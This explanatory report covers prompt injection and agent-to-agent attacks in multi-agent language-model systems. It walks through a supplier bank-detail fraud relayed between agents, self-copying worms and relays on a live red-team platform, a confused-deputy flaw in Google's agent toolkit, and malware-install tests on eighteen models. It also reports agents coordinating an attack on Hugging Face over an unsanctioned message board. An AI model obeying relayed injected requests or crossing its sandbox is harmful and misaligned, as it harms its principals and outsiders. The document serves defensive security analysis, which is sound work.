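# Attacker and victim roles when language models exchange messages

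## How one model's output becomes another model's input

A large language model is a program that takes in text and produces more text. Developers now connect these models so that the output of one becomes part of the input of the next. Many of the models are agents, which can use tools to pursue a task, for example by sending mail or running code. Each agent acts on behalf of a person or organisation, called its principal. Text that one agent receives from another is called a peer message, and the receiving agent may answer it, ignore it or carry out a request in it.

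Most security work on language models started from the simpler case of one person and one model, where it is usually clear who the attacker is. It is often less clear among agents, because a manipulated agent can go on to manipulate the next one, so the victim of one message becomes the attacker in the next. A safety analysis of such a system has to first examine what a model does with the text it receives, then follow these roles from message to message.

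### One stream of text

A model's input is a single sequence of tokens, which are words or fragments of words. The system prompt, which holds the developer's standing instructions, usually comes first. The rest of the sequence contains the user's requests, the model's earlier replies, the results of any tools (such as a web page or the contents of a file) and, when several agents work together, messages from the other agents. The model uses the whole sequence to compute a likely next token, adds that token to the sequence and repeats the process.

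Ordinary software can keep commands and data apart. *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, a December 2025 post by David C for the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, compares language models with databases. A website can send its database a query with a separate slot for data such as a visitor's name, and the database engine will never execute what is in that slot. A language model has no such slot, because it predicts the next token from all the text so far and processes instructions and facts in the same way. David C thinks it very possible that developers will never close this gap as completely as they did in databases.

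Special markers divide the text a model processes into roles. *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion* (Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell, 2026) uses five standard ones: system, user, the model's private reasoning, its replies, and tool output. The system prompt takes priority over the user's messages, and the model is supposed to treat tool output as information rather than as commands. None of the five roles is meant for a peer agent, so a developer who feeds one agent's text to another has to give it a role meant for something else.

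Role labels are useful engineering, but *A Lifecycle and Application-Stack Survey of Large Language Model Vulnerabilities* (2026) denies that they are a hard security boundary. Ye and colleagues have evidence on why. In a test on gpt-oss-20b, an open-weight model from OpenAI, they found that the style of a text affected the model's internal representation of its role far more than the label did. They took passages of ordinary web text, wrapped each one in all five role markers in turn, and trained a simple classifier to tell from the model's internal activity which marker was in force. Since the words were identical, the classifier could learn only the effect of the marker. They then applied it to a short conversation about gardening. With the correct markers in place, the classifier assigned the model's reasoning passages an average probability of 85% of being reasoning. With no markers,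 the probability was 83%. With the entire conversation under the user's marker, it was 85% again, and the probability for "user" was only 2%.

This complicates David C's account a little. A trained model does distinguish somewhat between sources, but it relies on a cue that any writer can imitate. One gardening conversation would be weak evidence for that, but Ye and colleagues report the same pattern in other models, where text in a user's style still registered mostly as user text even under the tool marker. They also report that, across 1,000 attempts to make an agent leak data, the success rate rose from 2% where the classifier measured the least confusion about roles to 70% where it measured the most.

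Peer messages seem difficult for a mechanism of this kind to handle. Because a language model writes them, they may well resemble the receiving model's own reasoning or replies, even if nobody intends that.

Testers can't tell from a single passed test why an agent ignored a command in a web page. The agent may have correctly identified the page as tool output, in which case it should ignore unfamiliar commands as well. Or it may have ignored the command only because it resembled attacks from the agent's training. Ye and colleagues believe that current defences rely on this kind of memorisation, which gives little protection against new types of attack.

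### Three ways to connect agents

In a pipeline, one model delegates work to others. In the Research system built by Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, a lead agent coordinates the work and assigns parts of it to subagents that run in parallel. To compare pension rules in ten countries, the lead agent might assign one country to each subagent and write its report from their results. Each subagent has its own context (its input text), so the lead agent may rely on a subagent's summary of a web page that was never in the lead agent's context.

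A discussion among equals has no such chain of command. Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, offers "agent teams", whose members share a task list, message each other directly and, in Anthropic's description, challenge each other's findings. For example, three agents might look for the cause of one software bug, each testing a different explanation and trying to disprove the others. The feature is off by default. The distinction between agent teams and a pipeline is not sharp because, according to Anthropic's documentation, subagents can also message each other if the main agent named them when it started them.

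The third arrangement is an open network, in which the agents have different principals. In the car repair example from the A2A Project's *A2A and MCP*, a customer's assistant agent reports a rattling noise to the shop's manager agent. The manager agent assigns the job to a mechanic agent, which asks a parts supplier's agent whether a component is in stock. The customer, the shop and the supplier have different interests. Ko, Jeong and colleagues (2025), in *Seven Security Challenges That Must be Solved in Cross-domain Multi-agent LLM Systems*, stress that no one has authority over such a network as a whole. A single company can set policy for every agent in its own pipeline and read every log, but when agents from rival firms plan deliveries together, no common authority can verify their identities, and each firm keeps its records private.

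Two protocols now standardise much of this traffic. The Model Context Protocol (MCP) carries an AI application's requests to tools and data sources, such as a search engine or a database, and returns the results. The Agent2Agent protocol (A2A) carries tasks, messages and finished work between agents that may belong to different organisations.

Neither protocol specifies how far a receiving agent should trust the text of a message. A2A gives each message one of two roles, "user" or "agent". In Google Cloud's reference, "user" means only that the message travels from client to server, so it doesn't rank the message as the roles inside a model do. The A2A Project defines a client as "an application or agent" that makes requests for a user or another system, so a request from a stranger's agent also arrives labeled "user". The developer decides what happens next. *A2A v1.0* (Ghumare, 2026) walks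 through a sample server whose code takes the bare text out of the message and passes it to the agent.

The receiver also learns little about the sender. Ghumare points out that A2A treats the other agent as opaque. A client gets a card with the agent's stated skills and address, and can follow the progress of its task, but does not get the agent's tools, memory, model or plan. The 28 July release of the Model Context Protocol (2026) requires every request to carry the client's identity, which in the published example is an application's name and version. This identifies the program but not where it got its text.

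Agents can also affect each other without exchanging messages. A channel is any route by which one agent's output can reach another's input, including shared files, forums and stored memory. Anthropic's documentation warns that agent teams don't get separate working copies of a project, and advises users to divide the files among teammates to prevent conflicting edits. Because the agents share one copy, an agent may also read a comment that another agent left in a file, and it may not treat that comment as a message from anyone.

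### Attacks with fixed roles

With one user and one model, the attacker is either the user, who targets the model, or a third party, who uses outside content to target the user through the model.

A user who attacks a model typically uses a jailbreak, an input that gets the model to do something its safety training should make it refuse. For instance, someone who wants help making an illegal drug might disguise the request until the model complies. The user is the attacker throughout, and anyone harmed is probably a person outside the conversation.

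Attackers can use outside content for prompt injection, which means placing text in a model's input that makes it follow instructions its principal did not give. In David C's example, a recruiter has a model score CVs. A candidate hides an instruction to approve the application in their CV, and the model follows it. Security specialists call this form indirect because the candidate never has direct access to the recruiter's system. David C compares the model to a "confused deputy", a program that someone with fewer privileges tricks into using its privileges for them. Engineers can repair a classical confused deputy, but he argues that a language model is "inherently confusable", so the sensible aim is to limit how often the trick works and how much damage it can do.

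The terms "jailbreak" and "prompt injection" overlap, and usage varies. Ye and colleagues count a jailbreak as a prompt injection when the user's message imitates a higher-ranking source, such as the system prompt. David C uses "prompt injection" for the developer's mistake of mixing trusted and untrusted text in one prompt and then relying on the answer as if the two had been kept separate.

Researchers who build defences usually specify each party's role in their assumptions. *Defending Against Prompt Injection With a Few DefensiveTokens* (2025), a typical example, divides the model's input into an instruction from a trusted user and data from untrusted outside sources. The attacker can insert an instruction into the data, and knows the user's instruction and the prompt format but cannot change either. The attack succeeds if the model responds to the inserted instruction, and the defence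 succeeds if the model ignores it and still does the user's task well.

That is a reasonable way to get a clean experiment, and it fits the recruiter's case, but it keeps each party in the same role. The user remains trustworthy, the data remain suspect, and the analysis stops once the model has responded. The roles in a jailbreak are also fixed, with the user as the suspect.

### Guardrails for one model

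A guardrail is a safeguard meant to stop a model from producing or doing something harmful. Developers can train guardrails into the model or add them around it. They generally combine several because, as Ko and colleagues put it, none is foolproof alone.

- Refusal training teaches the model itself to decline unsafe requests, commonly through reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which people's ratings of answers steer the training. The model carries the safeguard into every system that uses it, but the request has to look unsafe from the text in the model's input.
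- Input and output filters are separate programs that check text on its way into the model or out of it. Meta's Llama Guard, for example, is a second language model that scans users' prompts and the main model's replies.
- A ranking of instruction sources, or instruction hierarchy, tells the model whose instructions win when they conflict. Developers train the model to put the system prompt above the user and to give text from tools no authority to command.
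- Tool permissions are limits, in ordinary software outside the model, on what an agent can touch: which files it can open, or whether it can send mail at all. David C favours such limits because they don't depend on the model's judgement, and he passes on a rule of thumb from Simon Willison and Baibhav Bista by which an agent's privileges drop to those of whoever wrote the text it is processing.
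- Human approval puts a person between the agent's decision and its effect, usually for high-impact actions such as payments or deletions. The Model Context Protocol specification recommends that a person should always be able to deny a tool call, though it leaves the form of the approval to whoever builds the application.

Bisconti, Galisai and colleagues (2025) point out in *Beyond Single-Agent Safety* that this style of protection assumes one model answers one user under stable oversight, where someone can observe what the model does and its behaviour stays roughly the same from one occasion to the next. Their paper is a conceptual argument with experiments still to follow, and its larger claim, that individually safe models can add up to an unsafe system, needs separate evidence. Its description of the guardrails seems mostly right. It fits tool permissions least well, because an agent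 without access to a mail program cannot use it, whoever wrote the agent's input. But even then, someone has to decide in advance whose text the agent will handle, which is difficult once the text has passed through other agents.

Suppose the recruiter adds a second agent that reads the screening agent's assessments and books interviews. The booking agent may never see the hidden line in the CV. It may receive only a favourable, well-written assessment from the screening agent, sent through the expected channel with a request to book a date. Refusal training does not cover a request to book an interview, and a filter on the booking agent's input has no suspicious wording to catch. The instruction hierarchy has places for users and tools, but the screening agent is not clearly either. The candidate's text has manipulated the screening agent, whose output now misleads the booking agent. What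 has to change in a safety analysis when the sender is another model?

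## Working out who attacks, who passes it on and who is harmed

An agent can be both attacker and victim in the same attack, as the recruiter's screening agent was, so an analyst can't sort the parties into those roles in advance. Before testing, the analyst maps the channels between the agents, then labels each message with each party's role in it.

### Drawing the channels

The map is a directed graph. Each agent is a point, and each channel from one agent to another is an arrow, including channels the designers did not intend.

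A shared file, forum or database is best drawn as a point of its own, with an arrow from every agent that can write to it and an arrow to every agent that reads it. This also takes fewer arrows. A forum that a hundred agents all read and write needs only 200, while drawing an arrow from each agent to every other would take 100 × 99 = 9,900.

An agent can also pass text to itself. *AgentWorm* (Zhang, Wei and colleagues, 2026) studies OpenClaw, an open-source program people use to run their own always-on agents. At the start of every session, OpenClaw loads a set of text files into the agent's system prompt. An agent that can edit those files can write its own future instructions, and so can anyone who persuades it to edit them. OpenClaw also has a public marketplace for add-on skills, where a stranger can publish a skill whose text reaches every agent that installs it.

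The graph should also include people, both the outsiders who can send input and the principals who read the output. In tests by Microsoft Research, some agents forwarded made-up security alerts to their principals, so the attacker reached those people without contacting them directly.

When drawing the graph, it is safer to start from what each agent can technically write to, and who else can read it, than from the channels the designers intended. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026), in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, describe how the agents coordinated the attack over several days on an unsanctioned shared message board. According to Greenblatt's summary, there were about 1,200 agents, each in a separate sandbox, a closed environment meant to isolate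 a program. A graph based on the design would presumably have had 1,200 points and no arrows between them.

Next to each agent, the analyst lists what it can read and what it can do. These lists matter because an attack can combine the abilities of several agents. In *Prompt Infection*, Lee and Tiwari (2024) simulated a theft of personal data that needed three agents: one that read outside documents, one that could open internal records, and one that could write code to send the data away. The attacker could directly reach only the document reader, but the theft was possible because a path of arrows led from that agent to the other two.

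How much of the message history agents can see also affects how well attacks spread. Lee and Tiwari tested their system with every agent seeing the full history, and again with agents seeing only part of it, from the agents before them. Self-replicating attacks succeeded about 20% less often in the restricted version, because the chain broke if a single agent failed to pass the instructions on.

After an incident, an analyst needs a graph of what did happen as well as the map of what could happen. Liao, Zhai and colleagues (2026), in *Error-Propagation Modeling for Failure Attribution in LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems*, build such a graph from the logs of a failed run. They draw an arrow between two steps only if the later step used information that the earlier one produced, and they label the arrow with that information. If this graph has an arrow that the original map lacks, there is a channel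 that nobody had thought of.

### Labelling each message

Once the channels are on paper, the analyst goes through the messages and assigns four roles to each.

- The originator is the person or agent whose content started the chain that led to the harm.
- A carrier is an agent that passes harmful content or a harmful request onward, knowingly or not.
- The target is the agent whose behaviour this particular message changes.
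- The harmed party is whoever bears the loss. It is often a principal or an outsider who took no part in the exchange.

Each label describes a party's role in one message, so the same agent can be the target of one message and the carrier of a later one.

The target and the carrier are usually easy to identify, but the originator may be several hops back. Finding it requires testing whether the harmful act would still have happened if a given message were removed and everything before it stayed the same. If not, the harm depended on that message.

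The idea comes from debugging. In *Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?*, Zhang, Yin and colleagues (2025) look for the step that made a multi-agent task fail. They call the pair (i, t) a "decisive error" if agent i made a mistake at step t and replacing it with a correct action would have made the failed run succeed. The earlier steps stay the same in this test, and the later steps adjust to the correction. If a run contains several decisive errors, they choose the earliest.

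That definition needs adapting before it can identify an attacker, because many innocent messages are also necessary for a harm. If a manager tells an assistant to deal with the mail and the assistant falls for a fraudulent email, the fraud would not have happened without the manager's instruction. Zhang, Yin and colleagues avoid this problem by considering only steps that were mistakes. For an attack, the analyst can similarly consider only messages that contain the harmful request or the false claim that the harmful act relied on. The originator is the sender of the earliest such message that passes the removal test.

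Their method also covers only agents inside the system. If a fraudulent email came from outside, it would identify the first agent that fell for it. This is useful to an engineer who has to fix something, but it leaves out the attacker. An analysis needs both to remove messages, which helps to find who started the chain, and to correct agents' actions, which helps to find where someone could have stopped it.

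### A change of bank details

Suppose a small company uses two agents. The office assistant reads the company's inbox and can send messages. The payment agent can edit the list of suppliers' bank details and schedule payments, and it takes requests only from the office assistant. On the graph, an arrow runs from the outside world to the assistant, because anyone can email the company. Arrows run in both directions between the two agents, and another runs from the payment agent to the supplier list. No arrow runs from the outside world to the payment agent, so someone who looked only at that agent might think it was well protected.

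An outsider now poses as a supplier and emails new bank details. The last column of the table shows who would be harmed if every step in the chain were completed.

| Message | Originator | Carrier | Target | Harmed party |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Outsider to office assistant: the supplier has a new bank account | Outsider | None | Office assistant | The company |
| 2. Office assistant to payment agent: please update the supplier's details | Outsider | Office assistant | Payment agent | The company |
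| 3. Payment agent to office assistant: please confirm the change | None (an honest check) | None | Office assistant | None |
| 4. Office assistant to payment agent: confirmed, the details match the supplier's email | Outsider | Office assistant | Payment agent | The company |
| 5. Payment agent to supplier list: save the new account | Outsider | Payment agent | None (ordinary software) | The company |

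The office assistant is the target of the email and becomes a carrier one message later. The payment agent also goes from target to carrier, between messages 4 and 5. The company is the principal of both agents and wrote none of the messages, but it will pay its next invoice into the outsider's account and still owe the supplier the money.

The check in message 3 fails even though both agents do roughly what a designer might have asked of them. The payment agent rightly asks for confirmation, and the assistant finds the email and correctly reports that the details match. But the request came from that email, so the email can't also confirm it. The graph shows this problem before anything goes wrong, because everything the payment agent learns about the supplier comes through the assistant and no route leads to the supplier itself. A phone call to the number the company already had on file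 would have added that route.

Without the email, the assistant would have had nothing to ask for. Without message 2, the payment agent would not have known of any change, and without message 4 it would have kept waiting. All three messages therefore pass the removal test. The email is the earliest, so the outsider is the originator. Message 3 is different because the payment agent might have made the change at once if it had never asked.

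A similar pretext appears in tests of single agents. In one case from *MobileProbe* (2026), a security evaluation of agents that operate phone apps, a user wants to confirm a meeting by email. In a passage inserted into the email, the attacker claims that the sender's phone number has changed and asks for an extra confirmation by text message. If the attack succeeds, the agent answers the email correctly but also texts the meeting time to the attacker's number, so the extra confirmation is itself the harmful act.

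None of the labels depends on intent. If the email had come from the real supplier, whose bookkeeper had mistyped the account number, the table would look almost the same, with the bookkeeper as originator and the company as harmed party, although nobody attacked anyone. If there had been no email, and the assistant had misread an old invoice and asked for the change on its own, the assistant would be the originator. The removal test establishes that a message caused the harm, whether the message was a fraud or contained a typing error.

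Establishing intention requires separate evidence, such as a forged sender address or an account opened the day before. This is harder for agents, since it isn't clear what would count as an intention in a language model. The company should stop the payment and correct the supplier list whatever the intention was. Its later steps depend on intention, because it would report a fraudster to the police but might only ask a careless supplier to check its invoices.

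Calling an agent a carrier is not an accusation either. The assistant passed on a fraudulent request because it looked like a reasonable one from a supplier. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) points out that an agent is sometimes the wrong thing to blame, since several components may contribute to a failure. In the example, the defect is arguably the rule that lets the assistant confirm its own request. If the company replaced the assistant with a better model and kept the rule, a more convincing email might still get through.

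### When the removal test gives no clear answer

Suppose the outsider sends the email and also places a forged invoice with the same account number in a folder that the assistant reads. Either would have been enough to cause the loss, so the loss still occurs if the analyst removes only one of them. Neither passes the test, though together they caused the loss. The analyst can fix this by removing messages in groups, starting with those that contain the same claim.

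*DCFA* (2026), a method for tracing failures in multi-agent systems, deals with a related problem, in which several errors contribute to a failure and correcting any one of them doesn't fully repair it. The method picks the error whose correction reduces the failure most. This is sensible when the errors' effects add up, but it helps less with the forged invoice. If either document is enough to cause the failure, correcting only one doesn't reduce it.

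Chance also complicates the analysis, because a language model can respond differently to the same input, and a harm that disappears in one rerun may have disappeared by luck. The analyst would have to run the scenario many times with and without the message and compare how often the harm occurs. This can take a lot of computation in a large system, which Liao and colleagues cite as a drawback of earlier methods that rely on replays. In their own method, a language model reads the log and judges whether correcting a step would have prevented the failure. This takes less computation, but it relies on the model's judgment instead of an experiment.

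Zhang, Yin and colleagues had three experts identify by hand which agent and which step caused failures in 127 multi-agent systems. The experts spent about 84 hours in total and were uncertain about 15% to 30% of their annotations. The best automated method identified the responsible agent in 53.5% of cases and the exact step in only 14.2%. Liao and colleagues report improving on the previous best result for finding the step by only 3.45 percentage points on one part of the same benchmark and 4.40 on the other.

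These failures were ordinary mistakes in answering questions, with no attacker involved. An attacker trying to cover their tracks would probably make the task harder. An analyst can work through five messages about a bank account on paper, but shouldn't expect software to do the same reliably for a log of thousands. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* recommends a verdict of "unresolved" when the evidence can't distinguish between the plausible causes, which seems better than naming the most likely agent.

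### A worm and a relay on a live platform

The closest thing to a field test of whether roles change hands like this is Microsoft Research's *Red-teaming a network of agents* (April 2026). The researchers red-teamed a live internal platform, meaning they attacked it on purpose to find its weaknesses. The platform had more than 100 agents, each acting for a human principal. The agents ran on several OpenAI models, from GPT-4o to variants of GPT-5, and had different instructions and memories. A timer activated each agent every few minutes, so they acted without anyone prompting them.

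The agents could post in a public forum, send each other direct messages, schedule meetings, transfer a currency and trade goods. By the time of the tests, they had been talking for weeks. The platform had some basic guardrails. Agents voted on each other's contributions, those with low scores lost access to certain tools, and the platform limited how often agents could post and use tools.

In the worm case, the researchers sent a single message to one agent, requesting that it disclose private data from its principal's wallet and pass the same request to another agent. The attacker did nothing more. Each of the six agents in the test group received the message, disclosed the data, picked the next recipient and forwarded the request. After six hops the message returned to the first agent, and it kept circulating for over twelve minutes, until the agents reached their action limits. By then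 the agents had made more than 100 model calls, which the platform billed to their principals.

Microsoft Research describes every participant as "both victim and vector". In this report's terms, each agent was the target of the message it received and the carrier of the message it sent, and the attacker was the originator throughout. The harmed parties were the principals, who lost private data and also paid for the calls.

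The worm shows why the analyst has to apply the removal test to each harm separately. If the message from the third agent to the fourth had never arrived, the principals of the last three agents would have kept their data, but those of the first three would still have lost theirs. Only the attacker's message is necessary for all six losses. No plan included the worm's path, because each agent picked the next recipient from a directory. Because the directory and direct messages let any agent contact any other, the channel graph needs an arrow from every agent to every other.

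In the relay case, one agent held sensitive details about its principal, including a disability accommodation, a medical schedule, a preferred pharmacy and an emergency contact. The attacker wrote only to a second agent, in a single message that gave it a plausible reason to ask the first agent some questions and report back.

The intermediary wrote its own friendly request instead of forwarding that message, then expanded it into a questionnaire. Nothing in the new text pointed to the attacker, so after one hop the agent holding the data could see only what looked like a helpful colleague. Over five messages, that agent disclosed the sensitive details, which the intermediary passed back.

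Microsoft Research counts two harmed principals. The person whose medical details leaked lost control of them, and the intermediary's owner unknowingly had an agent working for an attacker. The losses are hardly equal, but the owner might well get the blame because their agent asked the questions.

Anyone who traced attacks by searching for copied text would miss this one, because the attacker's message and the questionnaire had little wording in common. The removal test would still work, since the intermediary would have had no reason to contact the other agent without the attacker's message. But applying the test requires a log that contains both messages, and neither agent's principal would have had one. According to Microsoft Research, the pattern is visible only to someone who can follow messages across the whole network.

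The relay also shows why arrows need a direction. The request went from the attacker through the intermediary to the agent with the data, and the harm happened when the answers came back. An analyst who drew arrows only for incoming instructions would have missed the leak.

These case studies, which also include a smear campaign and a false consensus among agents, are best read as demonstrations that such things can happen. Microsoft Research gives no success rates for any of them. The worm ran in a group of six on a platform with more than 100 agents, and nothing indicates how many other attempts failed. In the post, Microsoft Research calls for controlled benchmarks to measure the risks.

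The results also might not hold for long, because a few agents became more cautious during the tests without any specific instruction to do so. One wrote a manifesto about privacy that became a top post in the forum, and other agents later echoed its language when they refused attacks that had worked before. This is encouraging, but it means that an attack's success depended partly on what the agents had recently read, so any success rate from such a platform would need to include the date it was measured.

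### Earlier experiments and what came after them

Researchers had been studying attacks through intermediaries since 2023, in smaller and more artificial settings. In *Second-order Jailbreaks*, a report from a hackathon in October of that year, Terekhov, Graux and colleagues had GPT-4 try to get a secret password from another model. GPT-4 could speak only to an intermediary running on GPT-3.5, which did not know the password. In some runs the intermediary had instructions to be curious about the password, in others it had no particular goal, and in others it was supposed to stop GPT-4 from learning it.

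GPT-4 sometimes got the password even through an intermediary that was supposed to prevent this. The NeurIPS workshop version of *Second-order Jailbreaks* reports the same conclusion. But the rules favoured the attacker, because the intermediary was forbidden to refuse to talk or to end the conversation. Microsoft mentions no such rule in its relay case, where the attacker needed only one message, but its intermediary had no instruction to protect anything. Together, the two experiments suggest that an intermediary is not much of a barrier, whether or not it has been warned, though neither tested a current model that was clearly warned and free to refuse.

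In *Evil Geniuses*, Tian, Yang and colleagues (2023) attacked teams of agents by rewriting the role descriptions in their system prompts. Harmful behaviour became more common as the number of agents rose. A single GPT-3.5 model gave fully harmful answers to 15% of their test questions, a team of two agents to 29%, a team of five to 32% and a team of seven to 40%. They attribute this partly to a "domino effect", in which one manipulated agent leads others to follow.

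The trend is suggestive, but the teams differed in software as well as in number of agents. An attacker who can rewrite system prompts also has far more access than someone who sends an email.

Tian and colleagues conclude that higher-ranked agents spread harm more effectively, but the agents' positions in the workflow may explain much of the difference. When the researchers manipulated the agent that played the chief executive of a simulated software company, the team of agents failed to refuse in 75% of cases. The figure was 7% when they manipulated the programmer and zero when they manipulated the code reviewer. As they note, the company worked as a pipeline, and the executives came early in it. On a channel graph, an agent near the start of a pipeline has many others downstream, while the reviewer has few.

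*Prompt Infection* added attacks that copy themselves, in which each manipulated agent passes the attacker's instructions to the next. When agents saw only part of the message history, attacks that didn't copy themselves had trouble getting past two agents. Lee and Tiwari also found that GPT-4o was better than the older GPT-3.5 at recognising and ignoring the attacks. The attacks still did worse against GPT-3.5 overall, apparently because it often garbled the instructions or did nothing useful with them. A more capable model may therefore refuse more often but be more dangerous when it doesn't, because it is better able to carry out the instructions and pass them on. Their experiments used only OpenAI's models in fairly simple simulated systems.

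More recent work measures success rates, which Microsoft's case studies don't provide. Zhang, Wei and colleagues tested a self-copying attack on unmodified OpenClaw software in an isolated network. Across 2,250 trials with five different language models, the attack succeeded 63% of the time. The rate was 82% when the attack arrived through the skill marketplace, and the attack spread up to five hops. *Beyond Single-Model Injection* (2026) tested 14 ways of attacking a system of six agents and found an overall success rate of 31.2%. Four changes to the system's design reduced the rate to 4.2%. The 63% and 31.2% figures come from different attacks on different systems, so they aren't upper and lower bounds on a general success rate.

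*AgentWorm* also explains why chains of this kind tend to die out. Each model that passes the instructions on as text may reword them, and after several hops they have lost details that the attack needs. In Microsoft's relay case, rewording instead made the request more convincing. The results probably differ because a worm must arrive nearly intact to copy itself again, while a relay only has to preserve the question.

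## Checking whose instructions an agent obeys

A worm or a relay works only if some agent acts on a request that the sender had no authority to make. To judge how likely that is, an analyst needs the developer's published ranking of instruction sources and test results showing whether the trained model follows that ranking when the text comes from another agent.

### Where a peer message ranks

OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025), which sets out how the company wants its models to behave, calls its ranking of instructions a chain of command and uses it to settle conflicts between goals, such as helping users and preventing serious harm. A later explanation, *Our approach to the Model Spec*, describes the chain as a framework for deciding which instructions should apply in a given situation. Since September 2025 the order, from highest to lowest, has been root, system, developer, user and guideline,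 according to OpenAI's *Model Release Notes* (2026). Root rules are the parts of the Model Spec that nobody can override in any conversation, and guidelines are weak defaults.

On 29 October 2026, OpenAI reorganised its Model Spec around five values, starting with faithfulness to human intent. According to Infobae's *ChatGPT ahora tiene su propio manual de ética y valores* (2026), OpenAI sets the limits, developers direct their applications within them, and users direct the model within both. Infobae also reports an update to the chain of command, but the change seems small. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz compared the two versions in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec* and found the hierarchy fundamentally unchanged. However, the duty to control and disclose side effects moved from root level to user level, so a user can now explicitly waive it.

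Neither the five levels nor the role markers in a model's input include peer agents. The closest guidance is an October 2025 clarification, summarised in OpenAI's release notes, that a model may sometimes treat relevant tool outputs as having implicit authority if this fits the user's intent and avoids unintended side effects.

The rank of a peer message therefore depends on how the developer delivers it. Suppose the office assistant from the bank details example writes to the payment agent. If the message arrives as a user turn, the payment agent should treat it like a request from the company's staff, and the message could even waive the rule about side effects. If the same message arrives as the result of a tool call, the payment agent should treat it as information and act on it only as far as the user's task requires. The exception for relevant tool outputs is sensible, because an agent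 that ignored every suggestion in an error message would be of little use. But it also helps an attacker who can make a request look like part of the user's task.

Anthropic's constitution for its Claude models, in the January 2026 version, addresses other agents more directly. An operator (the business that deploys the model) or user has the authority of that role, whether it is a person or an AI. When Claude directs subagents, it acts as their operator or user, and what they send back counts as information rather than instructions. Claude doesn't have to follow instructions from agents outside this structure, such as one negotiating for the other side. If an agent relays an approval it has no authority to give, Claude should treat the message as a report that someone approved the action. Under that rule, the office assistant's "confirmed" would not have counted as approval for the payment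 agent.

An analyst can label each arrow in the channel graph with what the sender may tell the receiver to do and which principal that authority comes from. In a pipeline, the lead agent normally instructs its subagents, and they send back only information. Members of a discussion among equals can make suggestions. In an open network, the customer's assistant may ask the repair shop for a quote but can't order it to start work on someone else's car. If nobody can say how to label an arrow, the receiving agent will have to guess which instructions to obey.

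Both documents describe how the companies want their models to behave. According to CNA's *OpenAI says human intent at center of updated AI model guidelines*, OpenAI concedes that its current models do not yet fully reflect the revised Model Spec.

### The confused deputy

David C compares prompt injection to a confused deputy, which uses its powers for someone who lacks them. The comparison applies even better to a chain of agents. Norm Hardy described the original case in *The Confused Deputy* (1988). A compiler on a shared computer had permission to write to a protected directory that held its usage statistics and the billing records. A user with no access to the billing records asked the compiler to save its debugging output under the billing file's name. The compiler overwrote the records because it had no way to tell that it should use the user's permissions for that file and its own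 for the statistics.

This arrangement arises whenever one agent can do something that another can't. People connect agents because their abilities differ, so a developer can't simply forbid the difference. The office assistant writes to the payment agent because it can't make payments itself. The payment agent became a confused deputy when it acted on the outsider's request.

Pillar Security, a security firm, found a confused deputy of this kind in Google's working repository for the Python version of its Agent Development Kit, an agent-building toolkit with more than 90 million downloads. The news report *«Агент против агента»* ("Agent against agent"; Antipov, 2026) describes two kinds of agent in the repository. A public agent processed submitted bug reports and code changes, including those from strangers. A second agent had wider powers and was meant only for the project's maintainers.

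The public agent used an access token that belonged to a project member with elevated rights, so the system treated its comments as that member's. Dan Lisichkin of Pillar Security found that text in a stranger's proposal could make the public agent post a command, which the privileged agent would then carry out. The record would appear to show that a person had asked for a review and that Google's Gemini had checked and approved the code, although no maintainer had done anything.

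The stranger is the originator, the public agent is the carrier and the privileged agent is the target. Checking whether the comment came from a trusted account would not have helped, because it did come from one. The mistake was giving a trusted account to an agent that took in text from anyone.

The researchers showed that they could steal a token with permission to alter proposals, but Google pointed out that no bot merged code automatically, so an attacker still had to persuade a maintainer to accept the malicious change. Google therefore classed the attack as dependent on social engineering, which its bounty programme excludes, and did not pay. It did strengthen the repository's protection and decided to credit the researcher. Google's objection is fair, but a false record of a completed review would presumably make a maintainer easier to persuade. According to Pillar Security, a separate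 bot account for the public agent could have prevented most of the attack.

Pillar Security calls this the first practical example of one agent exploiting another. That is true only if Microsoft's April tests on a live but internal platform don't count.

### One request by three routes

A tester can look for misplaced trust with a substitution test, which sends the same request by different routes and compares how often the agent complies. For the payment agent, the request could be to replace a supplier's bank details. It arrives as a user turn in the first set of runs, in an invoice the agent retrieves during another task in the second, and as a message from the office assistant in the third. The model, its tools and the wording of the request stay the same.

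The tester has to decide in advance the right response on each route. The company's finance manager may order the change, so refusing a user turn from the manager would be an error. An instruction in an invoice carries no authority, so the payment agent should not follow it. The office assistant may pass on a request only if it came from someone entitled to make it, and the payment agent should look for evidence of that before acting. Equal compliance on all three routes would be a bad result because it would mean the agent ignored the source of the instruction.

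The test also needs a harmless request, such as listing the invoices due this week. Without one, an agent that ignored all the other agents would get a perfect score for security.

A model's responses vary, so the tester needs a fair number of runs. With 50 runs per route, compliance rates of 60% and 80% differ by 20 percentage points, but the 95% margin of error on that difference is about 17.5 points. The real gap could be anywhere from about 2.5 to 37.5 points.

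Keeping the wording the same isolates the effect of the route, but it can make the test too easy. In Microsoft's relay case, the intermediary rewrote the attacker's request into something friendlier, and a test with a fixed sentence would miss that change. A second round could use wording natural to each route, with the office assistant writing its own message. The result would be closer to what an attacker could achieve, but the tester could no longer tell how much of it came from the route and how much from the wording.

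Testers have to test a system like Google's as a whole, because ordinary software filters messages before the privileged agent's model receives them. This software should block a command that a stranger posts directly, but it lets the same command through when the public agent posts it. Testing the model alone would never reveal this difference.

### Eighteen models in 2025

In mid-2025, security researchers tested eighteen models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Mistral, Meta, Alibaba and DeepSeek. They compared three ways of delivering a request to install malware to an agent that could run commands on an isolated test machine. In the first, the request came from the user. In the second, it was hidden in a document that the agent retrieved to answer an innocent question. In the third, one agent read the document and asked a second agent, which had command-line access, to install the malware.

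The researchers used six versions of the request on each route and ran each version up to three times. They counted a model as vulnerable if it installed the malware at least once. The last column of the table uses the detailed results to count each combination of model and version separately.

| Route | Vulnerable models | Successful combinations |
|---|---|---|
| User turn | 17 of 18 (94.4%) | 80 of 108 (74%) |
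| Retrieved document | 15 of 18 (83.3%) | 63 of 108 (58%) |
| Peer message | 18 of 18 (100%) | 88 of 108 (81%) |

In the headline result, every model executed the request when a peer made it, including models that had refused it by another route. But counting a model as vulnerable after a single success pushes all three rates towards 100%. A model that complied in only one run out of ten would still have an 85% chance of complying at least once in 18 independent runs. Counted by combination, peer messages succeeded only slightly more often than user turns.

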